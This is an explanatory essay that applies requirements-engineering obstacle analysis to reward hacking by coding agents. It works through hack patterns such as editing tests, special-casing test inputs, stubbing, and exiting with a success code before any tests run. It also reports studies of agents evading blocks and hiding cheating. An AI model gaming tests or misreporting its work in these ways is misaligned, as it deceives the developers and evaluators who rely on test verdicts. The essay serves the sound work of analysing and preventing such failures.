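# Reward hacking by coding agents analysed as obstacles to the goal "make the tests pass"

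## Background: coding agents, tests, goals and obstacles

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task. People often define the task with tests, which are small programs that check whether other code gives the expected results. The request is then "make the tests pass". Agents have done this in ways nobody wanted, such as changing the tests or writing code that works only on the tested inputs. Researchers call this reward hacking. Obstacle analysis is a systematic method for finding out how a goal like this one can fail. It comes from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that deals with what a system is for.

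*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) describes an experiment in which a coding agent received the outline of a function, a test file with the instruction not to modify it, and the task of implementing the function so that the tests pass. The paper examines 42 runs in which the agent hacked the task. Some of the test files required two different outputs for the same input, so no honest implementation could have passed all the tests.

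An ordinary user who types "make the tests pass" assumes many things, including that the tests agree with one another. An experimenter who types the same request may have planted a contradiction in the tests on purpose.

### What a coding agent does with tests

In a typical session, the agent gets a request and access to a project's files. It runs a command, reads the output, and uses it to choose the next command, perhaps for hundreds of steps. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) lists what the record of a session contains: commands, file inspections, test runs, operations on the project's version history, network accesses and edits. The session produces a patch, which is a set of changes to the files. Automatic scoring usually depends only on the final state of the files, not on the steps the agent took to get there.

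A test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. A test for a sorting function might supply the list 3, 1, 2 and check that the function returns 1, 2, 3. The test harness is the program that runs the tests and reports which of them passed, and its report of pass or fail is the verdict. The specification is the statement of what the code should do, in this example "put any list of numbers in ascending order". Because there are infinitely many lists, the tests can check only a sample of the cases the specification covers. A pass is therefore evidence, sometimes weak, that the code meets the specification.

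Developers use tests as a stand-in during training because a computer can run them to score a great many attempts without human help. They improve coding agents through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, each attempt gets a score, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The Qwen Team's pipeline starts from changes that programmers made to public projects to fix reported issues. It separates each change into the fix and the accompanying tests, restores the project to its state before the fix, and has the agent repair it. A script then runs the tests, and the result is the reward. The pipeline accepts a script only if the script fails on the broken project and passes on the repaired one. This excludes tests that do not distinguish the two versions, but as the Qwen Team points out, it does not guarantee that the tests match the task as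 the instructions describe it.

In daily use, people rely on tests largely to save labour. Reading every line the agent wrote would take up much of the time the agent was supposed to save, while a test result takes a second to read. Users may also have no better statement of the task, since people often cannot say everything they expect of a program until a counterexample shows them what they left out. The Qwen Team judges that unit tests (tests of small pieces of code) need few resources to run at scale and are relatively hard to game, but cover only a small part of what the user intends.

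Incorrect code may pass the tests (a false positive), and correct code may fail them (a false negative). During training, both errors do lasting damage because a false positive reinforces bad behaviour and a false negative penalises good behaviour.

### Reward hacking and its forms

Reward hacking is scoring well on a measure in a way its designer did not intend. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a study of agents that build on their own code over many steps, defines it similarly, as obtaining reward without accomplishing the intended task. The word "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, but the measure can also be a benchmark score or the verdict a user sees.

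The definition does not require intent to cheat, or even a broken rule. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took the same position on cheating in evaluations in 2025. It argued that a solution that violates the evaluator's intent undermines the validity of the measurement, whether or not the model understood that intent. By then, the evaluation organisation METR had seen models modify tests and scoring code.

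The Qwen Team treats reward hacking as a special kind of false positive. Wrong code can pass a weak set of tests by accident, but in reward hacking the agent's own actions exploit the weakness. The two are hard to tell apart in practice, because code that handles only the tested inputs might be a hack or just a poor attempt. *TestJack* (2026), which sets out a procedure for auditing coding benchmarks, therefore requires the primary evidence to come from the code and accepts signs of intent in an agent's transcript only as supporting evidence.

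Much of what follows concerns three forms of reward hacking:

- Test tampering is changing the tests, the harness or the reported verdict. If the sorting function returns 3, 1, 2 unsorted, the agent edits the test so that it expects 3, 1, 2.
- Special-casing is writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs without solving the general problem. The "sorting" function checks whether its input is exactly 3, 1, 2 and, if so, returns 1, 2, 3.
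- Stubbing is replacing a function or check with a placeholder that does no real work. A function that should verify a password returns "valid" whatever the user types.

Detectors for these need some care, because most "if" statements in programs are there for good reason. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, counts a patch as reward hacking if it weakens an existing test or fixes only a narrow special case, but exempts ordinary boundary conditions and legitimate platform checks. It also reports tests written by the agent whose assertions cannot fail, but does not treat them as conclusive evidence of hacking. It does count a patch that changes only test files, although such a patch usually gains the agent nothing because grading relies on held-out tests that the agent cannot see.

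### When a correct specification is not enough

Requirements engineers know a more general version of this problem, in which software meets its specification exactly but still doesn't give people what they wanted. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson state it concisely in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). Zave recalls that the paper grew out of their puzzlement over basic questions such as what it means to refine a requirement.

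Their framework has three kinds of statement. The requirement, R, is what the customer wants to be true in the world. The specification, S, is what the machine must do at the points where it touches the world. The domain assumptions, D, describe the world as it is with or without the machine. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary taken from the 1997 paper, marks the difference by grammatical mood: domain assumptions are in the indicative ("is"), while requirements and specifications express a wish. The three should stand in this relation:

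D, S ⊨ R

The symbol ⊨ means "guarantees", so R holds in every situation where D and S both hold. Van Lamsweerde calls an argument of this form a satisfaction argument in *From Worlds to Machines*, and requires the statements to be consistent with each other. Without this requirement, the relation could hold trivially, because contradictory statements logically guarantee any conclusion.

*What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) gives the example of a building whose owners want only authorised people to get in (R). An electronic lock can detect what someone types but not whether they are authorised, so its specification is to unlock the door when a person enters a valid password (S). Meeting R therefore also depends on the assumptions that authorised people receive passwords, can remember them, and keep them to themselves (D). This may work well in an office. In a care home where residents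 forget their passwords and so share them with each other, the wrong people can get in even though the software has no bug and the lock does exactly what S specifies. This does not refute the relation D, S ⊨ R, which guarantees R only if D is true.

"Make the tests pass" has the same structure. The user wants working software (R), but the harness cannot detect whether software works in general. It can only report verdicts, so the agent is asked for a passing verdict (S). The claim that a passing verdict indicates working software belongs to D, and an agent that edits the tests makes that claim false while literally fulfilling the request. S here means the demand placed on the agent, not the specification of the code, which the tests were supposed to sample.

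### Goals and who is responsible for them

An analyst can't examine the assumptions one at a time when a single letter D stands for all of them. The goal-modelling method KAOS, short for "Keep All Objectives Satisfied", separates them. Its central concept is the goal, a condition that the whole system, including the people and devices around the software, should bring about or maintain. Analysts split a goal into subgoals that together suffice for it, which KAOS calls refinement, and keep splitting until a single agent can be responsible for each subgoal. An agent in KAOS can be a human, a device or a program, so the user, the harness and the coding agent would all qualify.

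Van Lamsweerde and Letier (2003), in *From Object Orientation to Goal Orientation*, use the emergency cooling controls of a nuclear plant as an example. Software should send a safety signal whenever water pressure drops below a set point, except during normal start-up or cool-down. The software can read the pressure but cannot tell whether the plant is starting up. One solution is to give an operator a "block" button and divide the goal in two. The software must override the signal if and only if the operator has pressed "block", and the operator must press "block" if and only if the plant enters start-up or cool-down. In KAOS, the software's part is a requirement, because the designers can build it in. The operator's part is an assumption (later writings often say "expectation"), because the goal depends on it but the software cannot enforce it.

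Unlike requirements and expectations, domain properties are true of the environment whatever the software does. Physical laws are domain properties, and so is the statement that train doors are either open or closed, an example from van Lamsweerde's slides *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2003). In the slides' test of completeness, requirements, expectations and domain properties must together guarantee every goal. This is Zave and Jackson's relation with D divided into expectations, which somebody has to satisfy, and domain properties, which hold regardless.

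A coding agent fits this scheme a little awkwardly. It is software, which suggests that the conditions on its behaviour are requirements. But its designers do not write its behaviour line by line, and a user's instruction to leave the test file alone does not prevent the agent from editing it. In that respect the agent is more like the plant operator than the plant's software. It is safer to list a condition on the agent as an assumption unless something in the design, such as a write-protected file, enforces it.

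### Obstacles, and the three steps of analysing them

Negating the assumption about the plant operator gives "the operator presses 'block' when the plant is not entering start-up or cool-down". In KAOS this is an obstacle, roughly a possible condition that makes a goal fail. Colin Potts introduced the idea in 1995 and found obstacles informally, by walking through scenarios in which people and software interact. *Integrating obstacles in goal-driven requirements engineering* (van Lamsweerde and Letier, 1998) defined obstacles precisely and proposed systematic techniques for deriving and resolving them. *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (van Lamsweerde and Letier, 2000) gave a fuller treatment.

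Van Lamsweerde and Letier argued that first drafts of goals are too ideal. For example, a journal's reviewing system might have the goal that reviewers return their reviews within four weeks, but a reviewer may have the wrong deadline in mind, a request may go missing, or an author's file may not open. Potts had found 17 obstacles for a standard test problem, a meeting scheduler. Van Lamsweerde and Letier's formal techniques generated all 17 and a dozen more. This is encouraging, but they already had a list of answers for this problem, so the result is better evidence that the method is thorough than that it can anticipate obstacles in a new problem.

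The three steps of obstacle analysis are identifying, assessing and resolving obstacles (Alrajeh, Kramer and colleagues, *Generating Obstacle Conditions for Requirements Completeness*). Van Lamsweerde's handbrake example in *From Worlds to Machines* is small enough to show all three. A car should release its handbrake when the driver wants to start. The controller cannot detect what the driver wants, so it releases the brake when the motor speeds up, on the assumption that the motor speeds up only when the driver presses the accelerator.

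The analyst identifies obstacles by negating the assumption (the motor speeds up and nobody has pressed the accelerator) and looking for something that would cause this. Switching on the air conditioning does. The analyst then assesses how likely the obstacle is and how bad the result would be. This one is critical, and very likely on hot summer days. The designers might resolve it by having the controller ignore motor speed while the air conditioning is running, or by no longer using motor speed and giving the driver a button instead.

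Van Lamsweerde and Letier advise starting the search for obstacles from the subgoals of single agents, because negating a high-level goal yields only a vague obstacle. They want the search to be exhaustive where safety or security is at stake. On assessing obstacles, van Lamsweerde warns in *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems* against confusing the likelihood of an obstacle with the likelihood of its consequences. For example, an ambulance's GPS may fail without the ambulance getting lost. Resolving obstacles tends to create new goals, which can have obstacles of their own, so the analyst repeats the steps until the remaining obstacles are acceptable.

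Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, applied the method to machine learning, using a simulated car that brakes for pedestrians. They searched for scenarios in which the car failed to brake properly, found some that involved children and bad weather, and treated such failures as evidence of obstacles. They also separated failures under the intended operating conditions from failures outside them, such as those in extreme fog. Their work does not cover coding agents. The sections below apply obstacle analysis to coding agents and their tests. This is original analysis, not a published result, but it can also draw on failures that have already happened.

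## Stating the goal: what "make the tests pass" can mean

An agent that edits a failing test until it passes has literally done what the user asked, but in another sense it has made the user's goal fail. Something is an obstacle only in relation to a particular goal, so the analyst has to determine which goal the user had before calling the edit an obstacle.

### The exact definition of an obstacle

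Let G be a goal, and let Dom be the domain properties that the analyst knows. In the definition that van Lamsweerde and Letier give, a statement O is an obstacle to G if it meets two conditions:

O, Dom ⊨ ¬G (obstruction)

O, Dom ⊭ false (consistency)

The symbol ¬ means "not", and ⊭ means "does not guarantee". Obstruction means that the goal fails in every situation where O and the domain properties are true. For example, "The code is wrong on an input that the tests leave out" is an obstacle to correct code, but "The tests cover very little" is not, because code can be correct even if it is poorly tested.

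Consistency means that O does not contradict the domain properties or, equivalently, that at least one possible course of events makes O true. Van Lamsweerde and Letier give the example of a device with the goal "if the device is running and the pressure is too low, the alarm sounds". Suppose an analyst proposes the obstacle "the device is running and starting up at the same time, the pressure is too low, and no alarm sounds". This would make the goal fail, but it can never happen, because a running device is no longer starting up. Without the consistency condition, any impossible scenario would count as an obstacle to every goal.

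The condition matters for coding agents too. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task built on programming-contest problems, in which the agent often assumed that it had access to the answers and tried to write code to read them, although there were none to read. METR counted these attempts as reward hacking because training might have instilled the habit, but was not sure that they amounted to cheating. Under the definition, "the agent gets its score by copying the stored answers" is not an obstacle, because it contradicts a fact about the task. So although reward hacks and obstacles overlap a great deal, some reward hacks are not obstacles.

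### Three readings of the instruction

Write f for the submitted code, so that f(x) is its output on the input x. Each supplied test is a pair (x, y) of an input and an expected output. "Make the tests pass" can then mean at least three things:

- (a) Reported pass: the harness reports that every test passed.
- (b) Real pass: f(x) = y for every supplied test (x, y).
- (c) Correct code: if the user accepts f, then f(x) is what the specification requires for every input x that the specification covers.

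"Make the tests pass" can mean producing a message that the tests passed, code that actually passes them, or correct code. Tests check a limited number of inputs, while correct code usually has to handle infinitely many. When the tests are good and the agent works honestly, users have little reason to distinguish these goals, because all three tend to be met together.

Real instructions often mix the readings. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), experimenters asked a coding agent for a function that follows its specification, said they would accept the work once every test passed, and ruled out edits to the test file. The request is for correct code, the acceptance condition could mean a reported pass or a real one, and the ban on edits restricts how the agent may get the pass. One of the five tests in each task contradicted the specification, so correct code could not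 really pass them all. Van Lamsweerde and Letier call goals divergent when some condition makes them logically inconsistent, and a wrong test is such a condition.

The sorting function from earlier shows which reading a hack obstructs. Suppose it has one test, which inputs 3, 1, 2 and expects 1, 2, 3. The agent changes the test to expect 3, 1, 2, and the function returns its input unsorted. The harness reports a pass, so reading (a) is satisfied. The goal of a real pass is not met, because the supplied test expected 1, 2, 3. The goal of correct code is not met either, but showing this also requires assuming that the supplied test agreed with the specification and that the user accepts whatever the harness passes.

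Now suppose the agent leaves the test alone and writes a function that returns 1, 2, 3 when its input is 3, 1, 2 and returns any other list unchanged. The function passes the supplied test, so the reported pass is real. But it leaves the list 2, 1 unsorted, so a user who accepts it has incorrect code. Special-casing code can also rely on clues other than the input values. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives the example of code that branches on file names.

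| What happens | (a) Reported pass | (b) Real pass | (c) Correct code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test tampering: the agent changes a correct test to hide a failure | satisfied | obstructed | obstructed |
| Special-casing: the code recognises the test inputs and is wrong elsewhere | satisfied | satisfied | obstructed |
| Stubbing: a password check always returns "valid", and the tests try only valid passwords | satisfied | satisfied | obstructed |
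| Honest work: the code meets the specification, but one test is wrong | obstructed | obstructed | satisfied |

The entries for tampering depend on the details. If the agent edits a test that its code would have passed anyway, the goal can still be met on all three readings. If it corrects a wrong test to match the specification, there is no real pass, but the code may be correct. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* counts any edit to the test file as cheating, even a correction like this. That is reasonable when the instructions forbid edits, but the agent has then violated a restriction on its methods, and the user may still have correct code.

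Under reading (a), the obstacles are ordinary problems such as a bug in the code, a harness that times out, or a test that no legitimate code can pass. Tampering gets the agent past all of these, so if the goal were a reported pass, tampering would be a way of resolving obstacles, not an obstacle itself.

Tampering is therefore an obstacle to "the tests pass" only if the phrase means a real pass. Special-casing, and stubs that the tests miss, obstruct the higher goal of correct code, which the instruction does not mention. They do not obstruct "the tests pass" on either literal reading. The higher goal is more useful to analyse because all three forms of reward hacking can obstruct it.

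### Asking why and how

KAOS has a simple procedure for finding the goals above and below a given one. Asking why somebody wants the goal leads to its parent, and asking how the system will achieve it leads to its subgoals. For a developer who asks an agent to make the tests pass, this gives roughly the following tree:

- Working code: the developer gets code that does its job.
  - Delivery: the agent submits code that the developer accepts.
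  - Correct code: accepted code meets its specification.
    - Somebody writes tests that sample the specification.
    - Real pass: the supplied tests hold on the accepted code.
      - The harness runs the supplied tests on the submitted code.
      - The harness reports the results.
      - The developer accepts code only after a reported pass.

The subgoals guarantee the goals above them only with the help of assumptions about the tests, for example that the expected results are right.

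Delivery needs its own place in the tree because reading (c) has an "if" in it, so an agent can satisfy it by submitting nothing. KAOS distinguishes "Achieve" goals, which require something to happen eventually, from "Maintain" goals, which require a condition to keep holding. Delivery is an Achieve goal and correct code is a Maintain goal. An agent that stops work and reports a contradiction in the tests obstructs delivery, at least for the moment, but it doesn't violate the correctness goal, and a developer might well prefer this to a hack.

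An evaluator who gives the agent the same instruction has a different reason for it. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes passing unit tests as a proxy for working code and benchmark scores as a proxy for competence. The evaluator's top goal is for the score to reflect the agent's competence, even if nobody ever uses the code. The agent should therefore pass only if it solved the problem itself and fail only if it could not.

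An agent that looks up a finished solution can meet one of the two top goals without meeting the other. Rogero cites an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. The audit covered 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks. An auditor model judged that in 63% of the successful solutions, the agent had retrieved a known fix rather than worked it out. If a retrieved fix is right, it satisfies all three readings of the instruction, and a developer with a bug to fix would usually be pleased. But an evaluator learns little about whether the agent could have found the fix alone. A company that uses the tests for training has a similar problem, because the reward reinforces looking up answers.

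The evaluator can also protect its measurement by excluding reward hacks, as long as it finds them. METR regularly checks for successful hacks and leaves them out of the capability results it reports. A developer who finds a hack can reject the code, but still has no working program.

### Obstacle analysis for systems that learn

Bennaceur and colleagues, whose simulated car had trouble braking for children, call their framework REAL, short for "Requirements Engineering for mAchines that Learn - and Fail". They write D(θ) for the domain under particular conditions θ, such as a child crossing the road in fog. A failure is a case in which the system S does not meet the requirement R under those conditions. The analyst treats the failure as evidence of an obstacle O for which

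D(θ), S ⊨ O and O ⇒ ¬R

In words, the system's behaviour under conditions θ brings about O, and O rules out R. Van Lamsweerde and Letier start from the goal and work out what could make it fail, whereas REAL starts from a failure that has already happened. Consistency is then guaranteed, because anything that has happened is possible.

A failure may still have happened under conditions that nobody needs to plan for, such as the extreme fog that Bennaceur and colleagues set aside. It moves on to requirements analysis only if the setting θ in which it happened is admissible, meaning physically plausible and within the system's intended use. A setting of 50% fog counted as admissible, because cars plausibly have to drive in it. Experiments that plant contradictions in the tests raise the same issue. If real projects sometimes contain wrong tests, as seems likely, a planted one is closer to the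 50% fog than to the extreme fog, though the frequency of such tests in an experiment may still be unrealistic.

REAL allows three kinds of repair. Engineers can change the system so that it meets the same requirement, refine the requirement to better capture what people need, or state more exactly the conditions under which the guarantee holds. For a coding agent, write-protecting the test file would change the system. Asking for code that meets the specification and a note on any test that conflicts with it would refine the requirement. Trusting a pass only when a person has reviewed the tests would narrow the conditions.

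In the braking example, the original detector failed consistently on children. Bennaceur and colleagues first tried a larger detection model. It scored better on a standard accuracy measure (0.55 against 0.47) but took 28% longer per prediction, and at short distances the car then braked too late. Training the original detector further on 1,000 labelled examples of child pedestrians cut the collision rate in the previously failing scenarios from 100% to 0% in normal weather. A similar attempt with only 50 failure examples had almost no effect. They also left the detector unchanged and had the car brake gently at 30% confidence and fully above 85%. The car then hit the child in 2 of 25 runs.

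These numbers mostly measure how well some ordinary machine-learning repairs work. Bennaceur and colleagues say that they did not compare REAL with another way of handling requirements, and no real stakeholders took part. The framework contributed a record of which assumption each failure had broken and which repair addressed it. The larger model fixed part of one problem and caused another, which is a useful warning for anybody planning countermeasures against reward hacking.

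Bennaceur and colleagues leave language models to future work. The closest published analysis of agents seems to be *Regret Dominates Surprise* (Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026), which builds KAOS models with obstacles for AI agents in elderly care and driving. The paper suggests that designers hold workshops around the question "How could the system succeed functionally but fail ethically or safely?" This would be a good question to ask about a reported pass. The paper also proposes a gate that computes a risk score from the agent's logs and, when the score is high, moves the agent to more careful reasoning or hands the decision to a human.

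Almohammadi and colleagues also applied the gate to recorded runs on AgentHarm, a benchmark that checks whether agents refuse harmful tasks. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of blocked scenarios rose from 175 to 189 out of 208, but the gate made almost no difference for five of the seven models. Refusing harmful tasks is also a different problem from reward hacking. An agent that special-cases the tests has accepted a harmless request and faked the result, so getting better at refusing harmful requests would not help. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an obstacle analysis of coding agents that game their tests.

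### Were goal models built for predictable agents?

One reason for this gap may be doubt about whether the method suits language models. In *4D-ARE*, a proposal for specifying what language-model agents should reason about, Yu and Zhao (2026) argue that goal-oriented methods were designed for deterministic software. They say these methods assume consistent behaviour, treat obstacles as exceptions and produce specifications for code, whereas language-model agents are probabilistic, need prohibitions as primary constraints and get their instructions in a prompt. They conclude that engineers need to adapt the older methods rather than use them unchanged.

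The complaint about consistency seems mistaken when applied to obstacles. KAOS has always counted people as agents, and people are not deterministic. Van Lamsweerde and Letier developed their techniques because humans, devices and software behave in unexpected ways, and their examples include people who change their minds and malicious agents who deactivate an alarm. The definition requires only one possible course of events in which the obstacle occurs. An agent that tampers with tests in one run out of a hundred therefore presents the same obstacle as one that does so in most runs, though the difference matters when the analyst assesses how likely the obstacle is.

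KAOS can also express prohibitions, such as "the agent never changes the supplied tests", as "Avoid" goals. The definition of an obstacle doesn't require it to be rare, so something an agent does most of the time can still be one, although "exception" is an odd word for it.

The point about prompts is stronger, since putting an instruction in a prompt does not enforce it. METR tried adding four different instructions to the prompt for a task on which OpenAI's o3 often hacked, with 20 runs for each version. The model planned a reward hack in 80% of runs with the original prompt and in 70% to 95% with the additions. The highest figure came from the instruction to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended. With so few runs, the differences could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign of a large improvement. This supports treating conditions in a prompt as assumptions about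 the agent, which is one of the adaptations the method needs.

Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious challenge in *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents*. They interviewed 36 practitioners and found that teams decide roughly what they need from an agent, build it, observe what it does, and then revise the requirements. If an agent's behaviour cannot be anticipated at design time, as Cannavale and colleagues hold, an analyst who only reasons from goals will miss some obstacles. Starting from observed failures, as REAL does, is a sensible response, but an obstacle then gets onto the list only after it has occurred.

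### Does the fault lie in the model's motives?

METR's explanation of reward hacking suggests a different objection. METR thinks the models understand what users want, partly because o3 disowned some of its hacks when asked, and says they "seem misaligned with the user's goals". Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, describes agents that commonly cheat on very difficult tasks and often do not mention it, even to a user who would obviously want to know. If this is right, distinguishing three readings of "make the tests pass" may seem pointless, because the agent already has the right reading and does not act on it.

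The analyst states the goal for the people who write the tests, build the harness and decide which code to accept, not to instruct the agent. They need it to decide what counts as a failure, and so what to check. A developer who wants correct code needs to check more than whether the test file is unchanged, because an agent can special-case the tests without editing the file.

The definition of an obstacle also doesn't depend on motive. If the agent changes a correct test to hide a wrong function, the real pass fails, whether the agent misread the request, repeated a habit from training or was after a high score. *Elaborating Security Requirements by Construction of Intentional Anti-Models* (van Lamsweerde, 2004) extended obstacle analysis to deliberate attacks by adding "anti-goals", which are obstacles that an attacker sets up on purpose. That model would probably overstate the intent of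 most coding agents. An attacker wants the security goal to fail, whereas an agent that pursues a reported pass may have no preference about whether the code works.

Motive matters when choosing a remedy. Clearer instructions should help an agent that has misunderstood the task. They would do much less for an agent that pursues the score, which might also look for another route if someone blocks the first. Rogero reports that when the Qwen Team blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site that hosts code, agents tried to get round the block with other commands. Their motive is still unclear, because an agent that mistook the block for an ordinary technical fault might do the same. METR also acknowledges that models may see some of its tasks as games in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge.

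Telling these explanations apart requires experiments on the models. Rogero describes a July 2026 experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, fine-tuned o3 on assumptions about what users, developers and the grading algorithm prefer. They then observed what it did when human instructions conflicted with the grader. The model strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as training progressed. This is some evidence for the score-seeking explanation, at least for o3. An obstacle analysis could not have provided this evidence, because tampering and special-casing would be obstacles to correct code whatever the result of the experiment.

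## Writing down the assumptions about tests and negating them

A developer asks a coding agent to write `is_prime`, a function that should return true if a whole number is prime and false otherwise. The developer supplies five tests, which expect true for 2, 3 and 7 and false for 4 and 9. The agent submits a function that returns true only for 2, 3 and 7. This function passes all five tests, but it is wrong on 22 of the integers from 1 to 100, because it returns true for only three of the 25 primes in that range. That is hardly better than a function that always returns false, which would be wrong on 25.

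The tests really did pass here, but the code is not correct. An assumption the developer made about the tests must therefore be false, and in an example this small it is obvious which one. Goal regression is a procedure for finding such assumptions systematically, including ones that have not failed yet.

### How goal regression works

To regress a goal, the analyst negates it and works backwards to conditions that would make the negation true. In a simple version of the procedure from Van Lamsweerde and Letier, the analyst negates the goal, looks for conditions necessary for meeting it, and negates each one. Each negated condition is a candidate obstacle, which the analyst can regress again to get a more specific one.

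One of their examples is the braking logic of an aircraft. The software should enable reverse thrust, which slows the aircraft, whenever the aircraft is moving on the runway. Instead, it enables reverse thrust when the wheels are turning, because it was assumed that the wheels always turn when the aircraft is moving on the runway. The negated assumption is "the aircraft is moving on the runway and its wheels are not turning". Wheels can turn only if they are out, nothing is blocking them, and the aircraft is not aquaplaning (sliding on a film of water). This gives three obstacles: the aircraft moves on the runway with its wheels still in, with its wheels blocked, or while aquaplaning. Aquaplaning played a part in the crash of an Airbus A320 at Warsaw in 1993, and van Lamsweerde calls it the "Warsaw obstacle".

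The procedure needs a small change for tests, because good tests are not necessary for correct code. A careful agent can write a correct `is_prime` for a developer whose tests are bad. The analyst can therefore start from wrong code that the developer accepted and keep asking how that happened, rather than look for necessary conditions of correct code.

### From wrong code back to the assumptions

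The negated goal is "the developer accepted the code, and the code gives a wrong answer on some input that it meets in use". (A developer who wants code that is right on every input in the specification can count all of those as inputs in use.) The analyst then asks up to four questions:

1. In use, is the code right on all the inputs that the tests cover? If so, it is right on the tested inputs and wrong elsewhere, and the tests were not representative.
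2. If not, take a tested input on which the code is wrong in use. Was the code right on this input under test? If so, it behaves differently in use.
3. If it was wrong under test too, does the supplied test expect the right answer? If not, the test itself is incorrect.
4. If the test expects the right answer, the code should have failed it. Was the test still in its original form when the harness started? If not, somebody or something changed the tests.

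Only one possibility is left after the fourth question. The harness had the original test, the code failed it or the test never ran, and the harness reported a pass anyway. This last step relies on the developer accepting code only after a reported pass, which was a subgoal in the earlier goal tree and which the analysis treats as a domain property. If the developer sometimes accepts code that fails its tests, the analysis needs one more obstacle.

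Each of the five possibilities is the failure of an assumption:

- Faithful verdict: if the harness reports a pass, every test ran on the submitted code and the code gave the expected result.
- Unchanged tests: the harness ran the tests that the developer supplied.
- Same behaviour: on a given input, the code does in use what it did under test.
- Representative tests: code that is right on the tested inputs is right on the inputs it meets in use.
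- Correct tests: the expected results agree with the specification.

The argument also works forwards. Let f_test(x) be the code's output on x under test, f_use(x) its output in use, and s(x) the output the specification requires. Suppose the developer has accepted the code, which means the harness has reported a pass.

1. By faithful verdict, f_test(x) = y for every test (x, y) that the harness had.
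2. By unchanged tests, these include all the tests that the developer supplied.
3. By correct tests, y = s(x), so f_test(x) = s(x) on every tested input.
4. By same behaviour, f_use(x) = f_test(x), so f_use(x) = s(x) on every tested input.
5. By representative tests, f_use(x) = s(x) on every input that the code meets in use.

The five assumptions therefore guarantee the goal. The proof still holds if the agent adds tests, because the second step requires only that the original tests be there.

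Strictly, an obstacle is the whole situation, for example that a change to the tests let wrong code through and the developer accepted it. A false assumption alone is not enough, because the code may still be right. Van Lamsweerde's slides treat an obstacle to a subgoal as an obstacle to the goal above it. This shortcut is useful, but it is exact only when the higher goal cannot be met without the subgoal.

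Here is a variant of `is_prime` for each obstacle, with the number of wrong answers it gives when used on the integers from 1 to 100.

| Assumption that fails | What happens | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful verdict | The function always returns true, and a line in its file ends the program with the code for "success" before any test runs | 75 |
| Unchanged tests | The function returns true for 2 and all odd numbers, and the agent changes the test for 9 to expect true | 26 |
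| Same behaviour | The function looks up its answer in the test file, and returns true if there is no such file, as in use | 75 |
| Representative tests | The function returns true only for 2, 3 and 7 | 22 |
| Correct tests | The function returns true for 2 and all odd numbers, and the developer thought that 9 was prime | 26 |

The same bad function appears under two assumptions, that the tests are unchanged and that they are correct. The code and the final test file are identical in both cases, so the developer needs a record of the original tests to tell which assumption failed. Special-casing also falls under more than one assumption. It usually makes the tests unrepresentative if the code recognises the tested inputs, and it makes the behaviour differ in use if the code recognises the test environment.

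### What testing research says about these assumptions

The list of five assumptions is original to this analysis, but it has a close precedent in Gaudel's *Testing can be formal, too*. Gaudel argues that nobody should present a set of tests without its accompanying hypotheses about the program. Bernot (1991) describes such hypotheses as expressing the gap between passing the tests and being correct. Larger sets of tests generally need weaker hypotheses.

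Much research has examined whether tests are representative. *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) considers a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. Dijkstra concluded that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...". Even if `is_prime` only had to handle the integers from 1 to 100, there would be 2⁹⁵ ways, or about 4 × 10²⁸, of assigning true or false to the 95 untested numbers. All of them are consistent with the five tests, and only one is right. Dijkstra's remedy was to look at the program's structure instead of treating it as a black box, and anybody who reads the agent's function will see the problem at once.

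Goodenough and Gerhart's 1975 paper, *Toward a theory of test data selection*, proved that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors, but the theorem is useful only to somebody who can show that the tests are reliable, which is hard. Zhu, Hall and May explain in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* that Goodenough and Gerhart wanted a rule for choosing tests to be both reliable and valid. A rule is reliable if a program that passes one set of tests chosen by the rule passes every such set. It is valid if, for every error in a program, some set chosen by the rule reveals it. Researchers soon found that no computable rule has both properties, and turned to practical approximations.

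These approximations can be misleading when the code's author has seen the tests. A common one is statement coverage, the share of the program's statements that the tests execute. The special-cased `is_prime` has only one statement, so a single test achieves full coverage. Another is mutation adequacy, the share of small, deliberately planted faults that the tests detect. If a tester changes the 2, 3 or 7 in the agent's function to another number, one of the five tests fails. The tests look thorough because both measures compare them with the submitted program, and the agent built that program around the tests.

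Gaudel's "uniformity hypothesis" helps to explain why a few tests are often enough for ordinary code. The tester divides the inputs into groups and assumes that a program that is right on one member of a group is right on all of them. The test for 7, for example, might stand for all odd primes. The assumption is usually sensible with human programmers, who have no reason to write code that handles 7 and not 11, but much less so with an agent that can see which number is in the test.

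Gaudel's theory includes the same-behaviour assumption in a minimal hypothesis, which requires the program's operations to act like mathematical functions, unaffected by internal state. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, also covers factors outside the program. It defines a stimulus as anything that can change a system's observable behaviour, including configuration settings, database contents and resource limits. If any of these differ between test and use, the same input may produce a different output. This can easily happen innocently, for instance if `is_prime` reads a list of primes from a file that exists only on the developer's computer.

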